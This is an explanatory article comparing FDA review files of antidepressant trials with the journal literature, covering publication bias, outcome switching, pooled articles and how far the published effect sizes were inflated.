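# FDA review files compared with the published literature on antidepressant trials

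## How the FDA learns of a drug trial, and how doctors do

Antidepressants are medicines for depression, such as Prozac, Zoloft and Effexor. Before a company can sell a new one in the United States, it has to convince the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the federal agency that licenses medicines, that the drug works. The evidence comes mostly from clinical trials that the company pays for. FDA doctors and statisticians examine those trials and write a report called the FDA review. Practicing doctors seldom read it. They learn about trials mostly from articles in medical journals, and a company can choose whether to write one.

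In the 2000s researchers began comparing the FDA's files on antidepressant trials with the journal articles. Trials in which a drug had failed to beat a placebo were often unpublished or published as successes, so the drugs looked more effective in the journals than in the FDA's files. The best-known comparison, *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner, Matthews and colleagues, 2008), covered 74 trials of 12 drugs. The same problem can arise wherever a product's maker both tests it and chooses which results to release, as companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) now do.

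### What a trial measures

Study 367 was one of the three main trials of Effexor XR, a slow-release form of venlafaxine, that preceded the drug's approval in October 1997. Erick Turner, a psychiatrist in Oregon who once reviewed drugs for the FDA and led the 2008 comparison, uses it as a worked example in *How to access and process FDA drug approval packages* (2013). The trial compared two doses of the drug with placebo, a pill that looks the same but has no active ingredient. In a placebo-controlled trial, patients are randomly assigned to the drug or the placebo, and in a double-blind trial neither the patients nor the staff who assess them know which one each patient received. Many patients with depression improve over a few weeks whichever pill they take, so only the difference between the groups is evidence that the drug works.

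An interviewer scores each patient on a depression rating scale to measure improvement. The Hamilton scale, in its common 17-item version, runs from 0 to 52 points and adds up scores for symptoms such as low mood, guilt and poor sleep. A trial produces many such scores, including totals and single items, on more than one scale, week after week. The primary outcome is the one result that determines whether the trial counts as a success, and it is specified in the trial's written plan (the protocol) before the trial starts. All other outcomes are secondary.

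Patients also drop out, and analysts have to decide how to handle them. An intention-to-treat analysis counts every randomised patient in the group they were assigned to. A per-protocol analysis counts only those who completed the trial as planned. People often quit because a drug is not helping or makes them feel ill, so leaving them out can make the drug look better than it is.

Since trials differ in their scales, researchers who want to average them convert points into an effect size. The antidepressant studies use Hedges' g:

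$$g = J \times \frac{M_{\text{drug}} - M_{\text{placebo}}}{s_{\text{pooled}}}, \qquad J \approx 1 - \frac{3}{4(n_{\text{drug}} + n_{\text{placebo}}) - 9}$$

Here $M$ is the average improvement in each group, $n$ is the number of patients in it, and $s_{\text{pooled}}$ is the standard deviation pooled across both groups, which measures how far patients typically are from their group's average. $J$ is a slight correction for small samples. Suppose that 75 patients on the drug improve by an average of 11 points, 75 on placebo improve by an average of 8.5, and the standard deviation is 8. The difference of 2.5 points is 0.3125 standard deviations, and multiplying by the correction, about 0.995, gives a g of 0.31. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 is a medium one, which in this example would be a difference of about 4 points.

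Reports often leave out the averages or the standard deviations, so Turner and colleagues started from the P value, which is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the drug did nothing. They used the P value and the number of patients to calculate the t statistic, then calculated the effect size before correction as $t\sqrt{1/n_{\text{drug}} + 1/n_{\text{placebo}}}$.

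The invented trial above has a P value of about 0.06, so it would miss the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance, although its patients did better on the drug. A negative trial is therefore weak evidence that a drug is useless. In *Understanding Antidepressant Research*, Turner (2009) told an interviewer that the drug had a numerical advantage over placebo in almost every trial that the 2008 comparison examined. A meta-analysis, which pools the results of many trials, can detect an advantage too small for any one of them to establish.

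### The route to the FDA

The company behind a trial, known as the sponsor, must tell the FDA about it in advance. Turner (2004), in *A Taxpayer-Funded Clinical Trials Registry and Results Database*, describes the process from a reviewer's side. A company that wants to use a US trial to support a marketing application first files an investigational new drug application, which contains the protocol. It submits protocols for later trials as amendments. The current rules, in the Electronic Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), require detailed protocols for mid- and late-stage trials, covering which patients may enter, what the control group gets and what the investigators will measure. A new trial may start only when the FDA has the protocol and an ethics board has approved it, so the FDA has the primary outcome on file before the first patient takes a pill. The sponsor must also submit any design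 change that significantly affects the trial's scientific quality, such as dropping a control group. According to Turner and colleagues, the protocol must also state exactly how the sponsor will collect and analyse the data.

After the trials, the company applies for permission to sell the drug. eCFR's *Content and format of an NDA* (new drug application) requires the application to report every investigation of the drug that the company sponsored. The application must include the protocol and statistical analysis for each controlled trial relevant to the proposed use, and a brief account of the results of any trial that the company stopped early or never analysed in detail. The company also submits tables of each patient's data, unless the FDA agrees beforehand that it does not need them.

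The FDA may receive less detail about unfavourable trials than about favourable ones, but the unfavourable trials are still in its files. An FDA guideline called for sponsors to describe efficacy results more briefly when a trial on its face did not support the drug, according to Pink Sheet's *FDA Clinical Guideline on NDA Statistical Section Allows Brief Reports*.

A physician, a statistician and a pharmacologist, among others, then write reviews. They check the sponsor's analyses and often rerun them on the raw data, following the statistical plan in the original protocol. Reproducing the sponsor's figures is part of their job, and FDA guidance quoted in *How to use FDA drug approval documents for evidence syntheses* (Ladanie, Ewald and colleagues, 2018) requires applicants to make that possible. The reviewers' superiors add shorter memos, the last of which leads to a decision on approval.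 For Effexor XR, the statistical review is 98 pages long. It reports that study 367 did not reach significance on its primary outcome at either dose, with P values of 0.37 and 0.14.

When deciding on approval, the FDA classes a trial as positive if the drug clearly beat placebo on the primary outcome, and negative if it clearly did not. Turner and colleagues used a third label, "questionable", for trials that missed significance on the primary outcome but reached it on several secondary ones, and for failed trials. "Failed" usually means that a comparison drug already known to work did not beat placebo either, so the trial could not have distinguished an effective drug from an ineffective one.

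It is hard for a company to select results on this route because the FDA receives the protocol before the trial starts. The company cannot quietly drop a trial after seeing the result. Nor can it present a lucky secondary outcome as the primary one, because the reviewers have the original plan and the data needed to carry it out. Switching outcomes would otherwise be tempting. If a drug does nothing and a company tests ten unrelated outcomes at the 0.05 threshold, the chance that at least one will look significant is $1 - 0.95^{10}$, or about 40 percent. (Real depression outcomes overlap, so the true figure is lower, though still well above 5 percent.) Turner and colleagues' point is that someone chose the method in the protocol before knowing what it would show; they do not argue that it is always the best method.

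### The route to the doctor

Nobody has to send study 367 to a journal. The sponsor decides whether an article is worth writing, its authors choose what to stress, and an editor accepts or rejects the manuscript. All of them may know the study's result when they decide.

A workshop report from the National Academies observed that industry has no compelling reason to publish trials that do not help to introduce a product, and researchers and editors also prefer positive findings. Sparks (2009), in *Prying Open the File Drawer*, adds that researchers who expect a drug to work may blame a negative result on a practical shortcoming of the trial that they would have overlooked had the result been positive. Sparks cites a reply to the 2008 comparison in which Ninan, Poole and Stiles defended an unpublished negative trial of low-dose venlafaxine. They wrote that the trial had helped to establish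 how the effect varied with dose, and implied that this was useful to a regulator but hardly merited its own article. Negative trials can therefore go unpublished without anyone planning to deceive. Turner and colleagues could not tell whether sponsors had failed to submit the missing trials or journals had rejected them.

When a trial is published, readers usually have no protocol to compare the article with, so they cannot check whether the main finding answers the question the trial was designed to answer or one chosen afterwards. Turner gives the example of a controlled-release form of the antidepressant paroxetine, which the FDA had reviewed for panic disorder. A review article credited the drug with success in three well-designed studies. The FDA's statistician had found one strongly positive study and one clearly negative one. In the third, the primary analysis gave a P value of 0.38,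 while a secondary analysis of "observed cases" gave 0.039, which on its own would have made the study look like a success. The secondary analysis included only patients who still had a score at that point, so, like a per-protocol analysis, it left out people who had dropped out.

Such switching was also common outside psychiatry. The National Academies report cites a 2004 study by Chan and colleagues of 82 randomised trials with public or private funding. In 62 percent of them, the primary outcomes in the published report differed in major ways from those in the protocol.

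Researchers have separate names for the ways journal articles can mislead doctors. Study publication bias means that whether a whole trial is published depends on its result. Outcome reporting bias means that the article on a trial omits unfavourable outcomes or replaces them with favourable ones. *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, 2022) treats both as failures of transparent publication, which means publishing a trial with the same verdict the FDA reached. Spin means that an article reports its results but draws a more favourable conclusion than they support. Usage varies, and in the 2009 interview Turner called data "spun" whenever a journal presented a negative trial as positive. The narrower sense is more useful because it separates spin, which a careful reader can detect from the article alone, from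 outcome switching, which the reader can detect only with the protocol or the FDA review.

### How outsiders obtain the reviews

The FDA wrote its reviews for its own use, and for a long time outsiders had to request them under the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public a right to US government records. For the eight older drugs in the 2008 comparison, Turner and colleagues used paper copies that other researchers had obtained through such requests. Reviews of the four newer drugs were on the agency's website, Drugs@FDA. The site now holds most reviews for products approved since 1998, according to the FDA. *Agency Posts Review Documents for Some Popular Prescription Drugs* (Asamoah, 2010) announced the addition of files on eight widely prescribed drugs approved before 1998, all of which the FDA had already released on request.

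A posted review can still be hard to use. FDA staff remove trade secrets and other confidential material, and for many drugs they did this on paper and then scanned the pages, producing files that no one could search. The medical review of Effexor XR is split into two files, and the list of trials given in the first file's table of contents is in the second. Turner regards this list as equivalent to a registry of every trial of the drug for that use before it came to market.

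The public gets the FDA's review but not the data on individual patients. Many reviews of later uses of a drug are missing, so a researcher who wants the FDA's assessment of Effexor XR for generalised anxiety has to file a request and often wait a long time. Drugs that the agency rejected are even harder to trace. The FDA announced in September 2025 that it would publish its rejection letters promptly, but it suspended the practice in April 2026 and resumed it in July, as Fierce Biotech reported. It appeared to have stopped again by November, according to *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures* (Liu, 2026).

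### The file drawer

People suspected that journals publish a flattering sample of studies long before these comparisons. In 1979 the psychologist Robert Rosenthal named this the "file drawer problem", after the place where researchers leave results they don't publish. In Rosenthal's worst case, as Sparks recounts it, a treatment has no effect, but about 5 percent of studies still reach significance by chance. If journals publish only those studies and the other 95 percent go unpublished, readers will see only successes.

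Rosenthal described the file drawer problem but had little means of counting the unpublished studies. Calculating what share of trials is missing requires a list of all the trials that took place, which can't be compiled from the journals alone. Researchers instead surveyed authors and searched the records of ethics boards and funding agencies. Public registries were also incomplete. Turner cites a check of 127 company-sponsored cancer trials that should have been on ClinicalTrials.gov, the US government's public registry. Sponsors had submitted only 48 percent of them.

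The FDA's files come much closer to such a list, at least for trials that companies ran to win US approval, because the agency knew of those trials before their results were known. The files included Study 367, for which Turner and colleagues found no matching article in the literature. When they added its result to those of the published trials, their estimate of the effect size of Effexor XR fell from 0.50 to 0.41. Rosenthal, who had written the 1979 paper nearly three decades earlier, was one of Turner's four co-authors.

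## Matching every submitted trial to its publication

Turner and colleagues began with the FDA's list of trials and looked for an article on each one, which is how they discovered that study 367 was missing from the journals. In this kind of matched cohort study, researchers take a fixed group of trials from a regulator's files and record whether each was published and with what result. They could instead ask companies for their unpublished trials. Turner objected to that approach in the 2009 interview, after another group had used it to rank antidepressants. Nobody could verify that the companies had handed over everything, or that the material they provided was a fair account. FDA reviewers, by contrast, had the original protocols and the raw data.

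### Forty-two trials submitted in Sweden

Melander, Ahlqvist-Rastad and colleagues at the Medical Products Agency, Sweden's drug regulator, published *Evidence b(i)ased medicine* in 2003. They studied five selective serotonin reuptake inhibitors (SSRIs, the class of antidepressants that includes Prozac) that Sweden had approved for major depression between 1989 and 1994. The companies' applications contained 42 placebo-controlled trials of the approved doses, each lasting four to eight weeks. Applicants had to submit a full report of every study they had carried out, along with whatever they knew about studies by others, so the agency's staff had good reason to think that the 42 trials were not a favourable selection. Der Arzneimittelbrief, a German drug bulletin, pointed out in *Evidence b(i)ased medicine?* (2003) that such documents were secret in Germany, whereas the Swedish agency could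 analyse them and publish its findings.

The team searched three databases, went through reference lists and asked the companies, which confirmed that the search was complete. The 38 articles they found, published between 1983 and 1999, contained data from 38 of the 42 trials. (The two numbers agree by accident, since some articles covered several trials and some trials appeared in several articles.)

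The drug did significantly better than placebo in 21 trials, half of the total. Nineteen of those each had a separate article, compared with six of the 21 trials without a significant result. Four trials, all non-significant, were never published in any form. That leaves two significant and 11 non-significant trials that were available only in pooled publications, which merge patient data from two or more trials, often without giving each trial's own result.

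Readers of these articles would have had trouble telling how many trials there were. Twenty-one trials contributed to at least two publications each, and three of these contributed to five. For one drug, two groups of trials were each pooled in three articles, which did not refer to one another and reported slightly different results. For another drug, an article on two trials appeared at the same time as an article on eight trials that included those two. The articles shared an author, but neither referred to the other. A later article reanalysed five of the eight trials by intention to treat, without mentioning that the other three had been left out.

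Melander and colleagues checked how much this repetition mattered by pooling the published results twice. They first removed every duplicate, which required knowledge of the agency's files. They then left in the duplicates that an ordinary reviewer would probably not have recognised. The two sets of averages differed only slightly, so duplication, though it made the literature confusing, did little to exaggerate the drugs' effect.

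The choice of analysis had a much larger effect on the published results. All but one of the reports companies sent to the agency contained both an intention-to-treat and a per-protocol analysis, but only two of the stand-alone articles did. The rest gave one, usually the per-protocol analysis, which tended to be more favourable. Melander and colleagues compared the results by response rate, the percentage of patients who improved by a set amount, such as a halving of their score on a depression scale. The intention-to-treat analysis counted patients who dropped out as non-responders, while the articles usually left them out of the calculation.

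Leaving dropouts out of the analysis can make a drug look more effective. Suppose that 100 patients start on the drug and 100 on placebo, and 30 drop out of each group. Of those who stay, 42 respond on the drug and 28 on placebo. If the dropouts count as non-responders, the response rates are 42 and 28 percent, a difference of 14 points. If the calculation includes only the 70 patients who stayed in each group, the rates are 60 and 40 percent, a difference of 20 points. The difference grows even though the drug caused no extra dropouts. If its side effects had made more patients quit, the distortion could have been larger.

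For two of the five drugs, the published articles drew on every trial the company had submitted, so missing trials could not have inflated the averages. The published benefit of those two drugs was still conspicuously larger than the benefit in the agency's files. Melander and colleagues concluded that selective reporting inside the articles was the main source of bias in the overall estimates. *Evidence of publication bias for antidepressant drugs*, an earlier summary of the work by Ahlqvist-Rastad, Melander and Beermann, had instead emphasized that companies never published a considerable part of the submitted studies. It also reported that, for one drug, the advantage over placebo was about 10 percentage points larger in the published trials than in all the trials together. The later analysis suggests that counting missing articles is not enough to detect bias, because the literature can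 be misleading even when every trial has been published.

The published literature also inflated some of the five drugs' results more than others, so doctors could not rely on it to pick the best one. Melander and colleagues warned that any recommendation of a particular SSRI from public data alone was likely to rest on biased evidence. They identified the drugs only by number, so readers could not correct for the bias.

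### Seventy-four trials in the FDA's files

Turner and colleagues, working outside the FDA, had the agency's reviews but not the companies' full reports. They therefore relied on FDA staff's accounts of what each trial was designed to measure and how it came out. The advantage was that other outsiders could obtain the same reviews and repeat the work.

Turner and colleagues included every randomised, double-blind, placebo-controlled trial of 12 antidepressants for the short-term treatment of depression. The drugs were all approved between 1987 and 2004, and the 74 trials had 12,564 adult patients. For each trial, they recorded the FDA's decision on the primary outcome. When a trial compared several fixed doses with placebo and found that only some doses worked, they used the FDA's overall decision on the trial.

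Turner and colleagues included results only for doses that the FDA later approved. This rule prevents a dose that was too low to work from counting against a drug, but it probably makes the results in the FDA's files look slightly better than they were. As they noted in their 2022 update, the FDA decides which doses are effective partly by how well those doses performed in these same trials, so doses that did well were more likely to be included.

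The team then searched for articles on the trials, first in PubMed, a database of medical papers, then in the reference lists of review articles, and then in the Cochrane register of controlled trials. If a trial was still missing, they telephoned or emailed the medical-information department of the company that had sponsored it. As a last resort, they sent the department a certified letter asking whether the results had been published, with a deadline for a written reply. They counted a trial as unpublished only if none of these steps turned up a publication.

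To decide whether an article described a particular trial, the researchers compared the drug's name, the dose groups, the number of patients, any comparison drug, the trial's length and the principal investigator's name. They accepted only articles about a single trial. If a trial had more than one such article, they used the earliest.

Turner and colleagues then had to work out what each article presented as its main result. Few of the articles named a primary outcome, so the team took the first comparison of drug and placebo in the text of the results section, or in the first table or figure that the text cited, and called it the apparent primary outcome. If it was favourable and the FDA's verdict was not, they classed the article as conflicting with the FDA. They extracted the data twice and compared the two sets to guard against copying errors.

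The table sets the FDA's verdicts against what happened to each trial in the journals.

| FDA verdict | Trials | Published in agreement with the FDA | Published as positive, against the FDA's verdict | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Questionable | 12 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Negative | 24 | 3 | 5 | 16 |
| All | 74 | 40 | 11 | 23 |

Of the 36 trials that the FDA did not consider positive, 22 went unpublished, 11 were published as positive, and three were published as not positive.

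### From 51 percent to 94 percent

According to the FDA, 38 of the 74 trials were positive, or 51 percent. A doctor who read every article would have seen 48 positive trials out of 51, or 94 percent. The change comes in two steps:

$$\frac{38}{74} = 51\% \;\longrightarrow\; \frac{37}{51} = 73\% \;\longrightarrow\; \frac{48}{51} = 94\%$$

The first step removes the 23 unpublished trials, only one of which was positive. The second step moves the 11 conflicting trials into the positive column. Each step raises the share of positive trials by a little over 20 percentage points. Much of the problem would therefore have remained if every trial had been published but authors could still choose their main result. With the 11 conflicting articles unchanged and all the other trials published accurately, readers would have seen 49 positive trials out of 74, or 66 percent.

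Turner and colleagues compared how often positive and non-positive trials were published in agreement with the FDA. This was true of 37 of the 38 positive trials and 3 of the 36 non-positive trials, a risk ratio of about 12. With only 74 trials the estimate is rough, but even the lower end of the 95 percent confidence interval (6.2 to 22) is a large difference.

The 12 questionable trials are the most open to argument, since an author might sincerely have thought that a drug with several significant secondary outcomes had worked. All of those that were published were presented as successes. When Turner and colleagues excluded the 12 and compared only the clearly positive trials with the clearly negative ones, the association between result and publication remained significant. It also remained significant when they considered only whether a trial had an article, which was true of 97 percent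 of the positive trials and 39 percent of the rest. The Swedish figures were similar, with 90 percent of significant trials and 29 percent of the others having an article of their own. The two studies are not fully independent, though, since both covered SSRIs from roughly the same period and probably shared some trials.

Small size does not appear to explain why some trials went unpublished. The median unpublished trial had 146 patients and the median published one had 153, a difference that chance could easily produce. The unpublished trials enrolled 3,449 people, 27 percent of all participants. Another 1,843 people took part in trials whose articles contradicted the FDA.

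The share of trials that went unpublished varied a good deal between drugs. *Adjustment for reporting bias in network meta-analysis of antidepressant trials*, which reused the 2008 data, puts it at zero for fluoxetine (Prozac) and the controlled-release form of paroxetine, 60 percent for sertraline (Zoloft) and 67 percent for bupropion. These percentages are based on very few trials, so one more article would have changed some of them considerably. Turner and colleagues found that every one of the 12 drugs had at least one trial that was either unpublished or published as positive against the FDA's judgment. Since Prozac had no unpublished trials, at least one of its trials must have been published as positive when the FDA had judged otherwise.

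### What counts as published

Eli Lilly (2008), the maker of Prozac, was among the first to object. In a statement issued the day after the comparison appeared, it said that press coverage had wrongly implied that the company suppressed negative results. It pointed out, correctly, that the comparison listed no Prozac trial as unpublished. Turner and colleagues had listed two trials of Cymbalta, Lilly's newer antidepressant, as unpublished. Lilly disputed this, saying that the results of both trials, HMAT-A and HMAQ-B, had appeared in two peer-reviewed journals, in 2002 and 2003, and on the company's website since 2004. The comparison had excluded those journal articles because they combined data from more than one trial. Lilly thought this rule might suit an academic discussion but should not be used to judge whether a company had been open about its data.

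Turner and colleagues wrote in the original paper that, because they excluded articles on multiple trials, they had probably counted some trials as unpublished that were technically published, though they did not know how many. A decade later, in *Hiding negative trials by pooling them* (2018), de Vries, Roest and two colleagues, including Turner, looked for the missing trials in pooled articles. They searched three databases for English-language articles up to August 2017.

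De Vries and colleagues' list of trials can be used to trace the 23 that were counted as unpublished in 2008. Eighteen had appeared in at least one pooled article. One, the paroxetine trial UK-06, had been published in its own article in 1989, but the database searches and letters had not uncovered it. No publication was found for the remaining four, two of nefazodone, one of paroxetine and one of sertraline.

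Lilly's objection therefore applied well beyond its own drug. If any appearance in a journal counts as publication, the unpublished share falls from 31 percent to about 5 percent, or 4 of 74 trials. In the earlier Swedish study, similarly, 4 of 42 trials were absent from the public record altogether. The 31 percent is better read as the share of trials for which Turner and colleagues found no separate article.

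That is still useful to measure, because readers could often learn little from a pooled article about whether a trial had succeeded. The two missing bupropion trials, for instance, appeared in a single pooled article about safety. In pooled articles meant to compare a drug's efficacy with placebo, de Vries and colleagues found separate results for only three of the 18 trials. Two of the three were the Cymbalta trials that Lilly had named, so Lilly had a fair case about those two, but it was a poor defence of the practice in general.

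The same check showed that Turner and colleagues had also made the opposite mistake in 2008, when they accepted a pooled analysis as the publication for two trials of controlled-release paroxetine. Applying their rule consistently would add those two trials to the unpublished group and remove UK-06, for a total of 24 unpublished trials instead of 23.

Later papers by overlapping teams also classify a few trials differently, so their totals do not always match. In *Hiding negative trials by pooling them* (2018), de Vries and colleagues added 31 trials of newer antidepressants to the original 74 and counted 54 positive trials and 51 others. In *The cumulative effect of reporting and citation biases on the apparent efficacy of treatments*, published the same year, a team also led by de Vries counted 53 positive trials and 52 others. For the older drugs alone, the 2022 update by Turner and colleagues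 counts 37 non-positive trials, four of them transparently published, compared with 36 and three in the original. This raises the share of non-positive trials that were transparently published from 8 percent to 11 percent.

The other debatable rule treats the first comparison reported in an article as its main result. A more lenient rule, allowing that authors might have had an innocent reason for reporting a secondary outcome first, could have changed the classification of at most two of the 11 conflicting articles. Those two reported the protocol's primary outcome less prominently, and the other nine omitted it. Turner and colleagues described the 11 articles as conveying a positive outcome "in our opinion", which is fair because the impression an article gives is a matter of judgment.

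### Sponsors, authors or editors

Neither study followed manuscripts from the company to the journal, so neither could establish who was responsible for the missing articles. The companies denied hiding anything. A spokeswoman for Wyeth, the maker of Effexor, told American Medical News (2008) that the company was committed to full transparency and released its data through abstracts and presentations as well as articles. A company may consider a conference abstract sufficient disclosure, but Turner and colleagues were asking what a doctor would learn from the journals.

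Another possible defence is that some trials were too flawed to merit an article. Turner and colleagues replied that well-funded companies had run these trials to international guidelines. They added that participants had put themselves at risk and were owed a convincing public reason if the results went unpublished.

Some of the other findings are hard to blame on editors. Rejection can explain why a trial has no article, but not why the same trials in the Swedish study appeared in several articles that did not mention one another. Editors working separately at different journals are also unlikely to have caused the repeated choice of the per-protocol analysis. Readers usually saw only one of the two analyses that the authors and sponsors had.

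Companies evidently could get data from unsuccessful trials into journals through pooled articles. De Vries and colleagues traced 18 trials to such articles, and 17 of these were ones the FDA had not judged positive. At least one industry employee was an author on 97 of the 107 pooled articles in their full collection. A company may still have first written a separate article on one of these trials and pooled the data only after journals had rejected it. To find out, researchers would need the companies' and journals' records of which manuscripts existed, who submitted them and what the editors decided.

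## How far the published record overstated the drugs' benefit

The FDA judged 51 percent of the trials positive, while in the journals 94 percent looked positive. The gap is a poor guide to how badly the journals misled doctors about the drugs. A trial with a P value of 0.04 counts as positive and one with a P value of 0.06 does not, although patients may have done almost equally well in both. Turner and colleagues therefore also measured the size of the benefit. They pooled the trials of the 12 drugs twice, once from the FDA's reviews and once from the journal articles, and compared the two averages.

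### Two meta-analyses of the same trials

A paired meta-analysis of this kind applies the same statistical method to the same drugs and changes only the source of the data. If the two averages differ, it must be because some trials were never published as articles or because the articles reported different results from the FDA's.

Turner and colleagues could work backwards from a trial's P value to its effect size because the t statistic, which determines the P value, already contains the effect size. It is the difference between the groups divided by the standard error of that difference:

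$$t = \frac{M_{\text{drug}} - M_{\text{placebo}}}{s_{\text{pooled}}\sqrt{\dfrac{1}{n_{\text{drug}}} + \dfrac{1}{n_{\text{placebo}}}}}$$

The effect size g is the difference between the drug and placebo groups, measured in standard deviations. When the groups are the same size, g is t multiplied by the square root of 2/n, where n is the number of patients in each group. This multiplication cancels the part of t that depends on the number of patients. In a trial with 75 patients in each group, a P value of exactly 0.05 corresponds to a t of 1.98. The square root of 2/75 is 0.163, so g is about 0.32, and the small-sample correction hardly changes it. With 300 patients in each group, the same P value would give a g of only 0.16, so readers can learn little from a P value alone about how much a drug helps.

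If patients on the drug did worse than those on placebo, the researchers gave the t statistic a minus sign. Some reports gave only "P below 0.05" or "not significant", so the researchers used a set procedure to fill in a value. When a trial tested several doses, they combined them into a single effect size, giving more weight to the larger groups.

They then averaged the trials with a random-effects model, which allows for the possibility that the drug truly works better in some trials than in others:

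$$\bar{g} = \frac{\sum w_i\, g_i}{\sum w_i}, \qquad w_i = \frac{1}{v_i + \tau^2}$$

Here $v_i$ is the uncertainty in trial $i$ due to its limited number of patients, and $\tau^2$ is the variance of the true effect between trials. Large trials have a small $v_i$, so they get more weight.

The average effect size was 0.31 in the FDA's data (95 percent confidence interval 0.27 to 0.35) and 0.41 in the journal articles (0.36 to 0.45), so the published benefit was 32 percent larger. On a depression scale with a standard deviation of 8 points, these effect sizes correspond to advantages over placebo of 2.5 and 3.3 points.

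All 12 drugs looked more effective in the journals than in the FDA files. If each drug had been equally likely to look better or worse in the journals, the chance of all 12 looking better would have been 1 in 4,096. The size of the difference varied a great deal from drug to drug.

| Drug | Trials with their own article, out of all FDA trials | Effect size, FDA | Effect size, journals | Increase |
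|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nefazodone | 4 of 6 | 0.26 | 0.44 | 69% |
| Sertraline | 2 of 5 | 0.26 | 0.42 | 64% |
| Mirtazapine | 6 of 10 | 0.35 | 0.57 | 61% |
| Bupropion | 1 of 3 | 0.17 | 0.27 | 55% |
| Paroxetine | 10 of 16 | 0.42 | 0.59 | 40% |
| Duloxetine | 6 of 8 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 33% |
| Venlafaxine | 5 of 6 | 0.40 | 0.51 | 28% |
| Venlafaxine XR | 2 of 3 | 0.40 | 0.51 | 27% |
| Citalopram | 4 of 5 | 0.24 | 0.30 | 25% |
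| Escitalopram | 3 of 4 | 0.31 | 0.36 | 16% |
| Fluoxetine | 5 of 5 | 0.26 | 0.29 | 14% |
| Paroxetine CR | 3 of 3 | 0.32 | 0.36 | 11% |

(The percentages come from unrounded effect sizes. The figures for venlafaxine XR differ by 0.01 from those in Turner's later worked example.)

A large percentage increase can be small in absolute terms. Bupropion's 55 percent is a rise of 0.10 from a very low base, and the published figure comes from a single trial. In Turner and colleagues' 2022 restatement of the results, the absolute increases ranged from 0.03 for controlled-release paroxetine to 0.22 for mirtazapine, with a median of 0.10.

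An error of 0.10 in the effect size can lead researchers to plan trials that are too small. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of size g at the usual significance threshold, a trial needs about $15.7/g^2$ patients in each group. A researcher who trusted the journals' 0.41 would recruit 93 per group, but detecting an effect of 0.31 takes 163. With only 93, the chance of detecting it drops to about 56 percent. Turner and colleagues warned of this problem, because trials that are too small waste money and volunteers' efforts.

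The companies' own trials were even smaller, with a median of about 150 patients. If a drug's true effect size is 0.31, a trial with 75 patients in each group will reach statistical significance a little under half the time. That is close to the 51 percent of trials that the FDA counted as positive, though the comparison is rough because many trials had more than two groups. The failure rate is therefore about what one would expect from such small trials of modestly effective drugs.

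A trial with 75 patients per group reaches significance only if its observed effect size is at least 0.32, which is above the true average. If journals published only the trials that reached significance, the published literature would overstate the drugs' benefit even if every article reported its trial accurately.

### Missing trials and altered results

Turner and colleagues also calculated FDA-based effect sizes separately for the trials that had an article and for those that did not. The 51 published trials averaged 0.37 and the 23 unpublished ones 0.15. With the first of these numbers, the gap between the FDA's files and the journals can be split in two:

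$$\underset{\text{all 74 trials, FDA data}}{0.31} \;\longrightarrow\; \underset{\text{51 published trials, FDA data}}{0.37} \;\longrightarrow\; \underset{\text{51 published trials, journal data}}{0.41}$$

Leaving out the 23 trials without an article adds about 0.06 to the effect size. Replacing the FDA's results for the other 51 with the results in the articles adds about 0.04. Missing trials account for roughly 60 percent of the exaggeration and altered reporting for the other 40 percent. Because these figures are differences between rounded numbers, the missing trials' share could be anywhere from about 50 to 70 percent.

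Most articles agreed with the FDA's verdict, so the average rise of 0.04 may understate the rise in those that contradicted it. If those 11 articles accounted for the whole rise, their average increase would be nearly 0.2, more than half the drugs' real effect. Fluoxetine and controlled-release paroxetine, which had the two smallest increases, had no missing trials by the 2008 count, so altered reporting must explain all of their inflation.

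On average, the unpublished trials still favoured the drugs slightly, with an effect size of 0.15 (confidence interval 0.08 to 0.22).

In Sweden, Melander and colleagues had found that altered reporting was the main cause of the exaggeration. Part of their disagreement with Turner and colleagues comes from definitions. The Swedish team, unlike Turner's, counted pooled articles as publications, which left very few missing trials to cause bias.

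The two teams also measured benefit differently. The Swedish comparison used response rates, which could change greatly when dropouts were excluded. In the most extreme case, an article reported a response rate 51 percentage points higher on the drug than on placebo, while the intention-to-treat analysis found no difference. In five other cases the overestimate was between 10 and 25 points, and it tended to be greater in smaller trials. The FDA's reviews generally used average scores, carrying forward the last score of any patient who left early. This method penalizes dropouts less than counting them all as failures, so excluding them probably changes the result less.

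I doubt there is a single correct split between the two causes, because the split depends on what counts as published and how one measures benefit.

### Which drug looks best

In the Swedish study, one SSRI was barely better than placebo in the submitted trials but looked about as good as most of its competitors in the published data. Another was unremarkable in the submitted trials but looked substantially better than the rest in the published data.

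Doctors who have decided to prescribe an antidepressant mostly want to know which one to choose. Companies seldom test their drugs against all the competitors, so researchers compare drugs indirectly. If drug A beats placebo by 0.40 and drug B beats placebo by 0.30, they infer that A beats B by 0.10. A network meta-analysis combines such indirect comparisons with any direct ones across many drugs. Trinquart, Abbé and Ravaud (2012), in *Impact of Reporting Bias in Network Meta-Analysis of Antidepressant Placebo-Controlled Trials*, ran one on the FDA data that Turner and colleagues had collected and another on the matching journal data.

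The journals inflated some drugs' effect sizes much more than others', so the errors don't cancel out when the drugs are compared. The real differences between drugs are small. Effect sizes range from 0.17 to 0.42 on FDA data, so an extra 0.22 can move a drug most of the way up the list. By simple subtraction, mirtazapine is 0.05 behind venlafaxine on FDA data (0.35 against 0.40) but 0.06 ahead in the journals (0.57 against 0.51).

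Twelve drugs make 66 possible pairs. For 30 of them, the published estimate differed from the FDA-based one by at least 100 percent, meaning it was at least twice as large or pointed the other way. For 44 pairs, the difference was at least 50 percent. These percentages are large partly because many of the true differences are close to zero, and a change from 0.01 to 0.03 counts as 200 percent. Two other results are easier to interpret. In 13 pairs, the drug that did better in the FDA data did worse in the published data. The published data also appeared to show a statistically significant difference for nine pairs, while the FDA data supported only two.

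Trinquart and colleagues also estimated each drug's chance of being the best of the 12. They used a statistical model to produce a range of plausible effects for each drug, then drew from those ranges many times and counted how often each drug came first. On FDA data, paroxetine led with 34 percent, followed by venlafaxine XR with 26 percent and venlafaxine with 19 percent, while mirtazapine had 7 percent. On published data, mirtazapine's chance rose to 30 percent, tying it with paroxetine for first place, and the two forms of venlafaxine fell to 15 and 8 percent.

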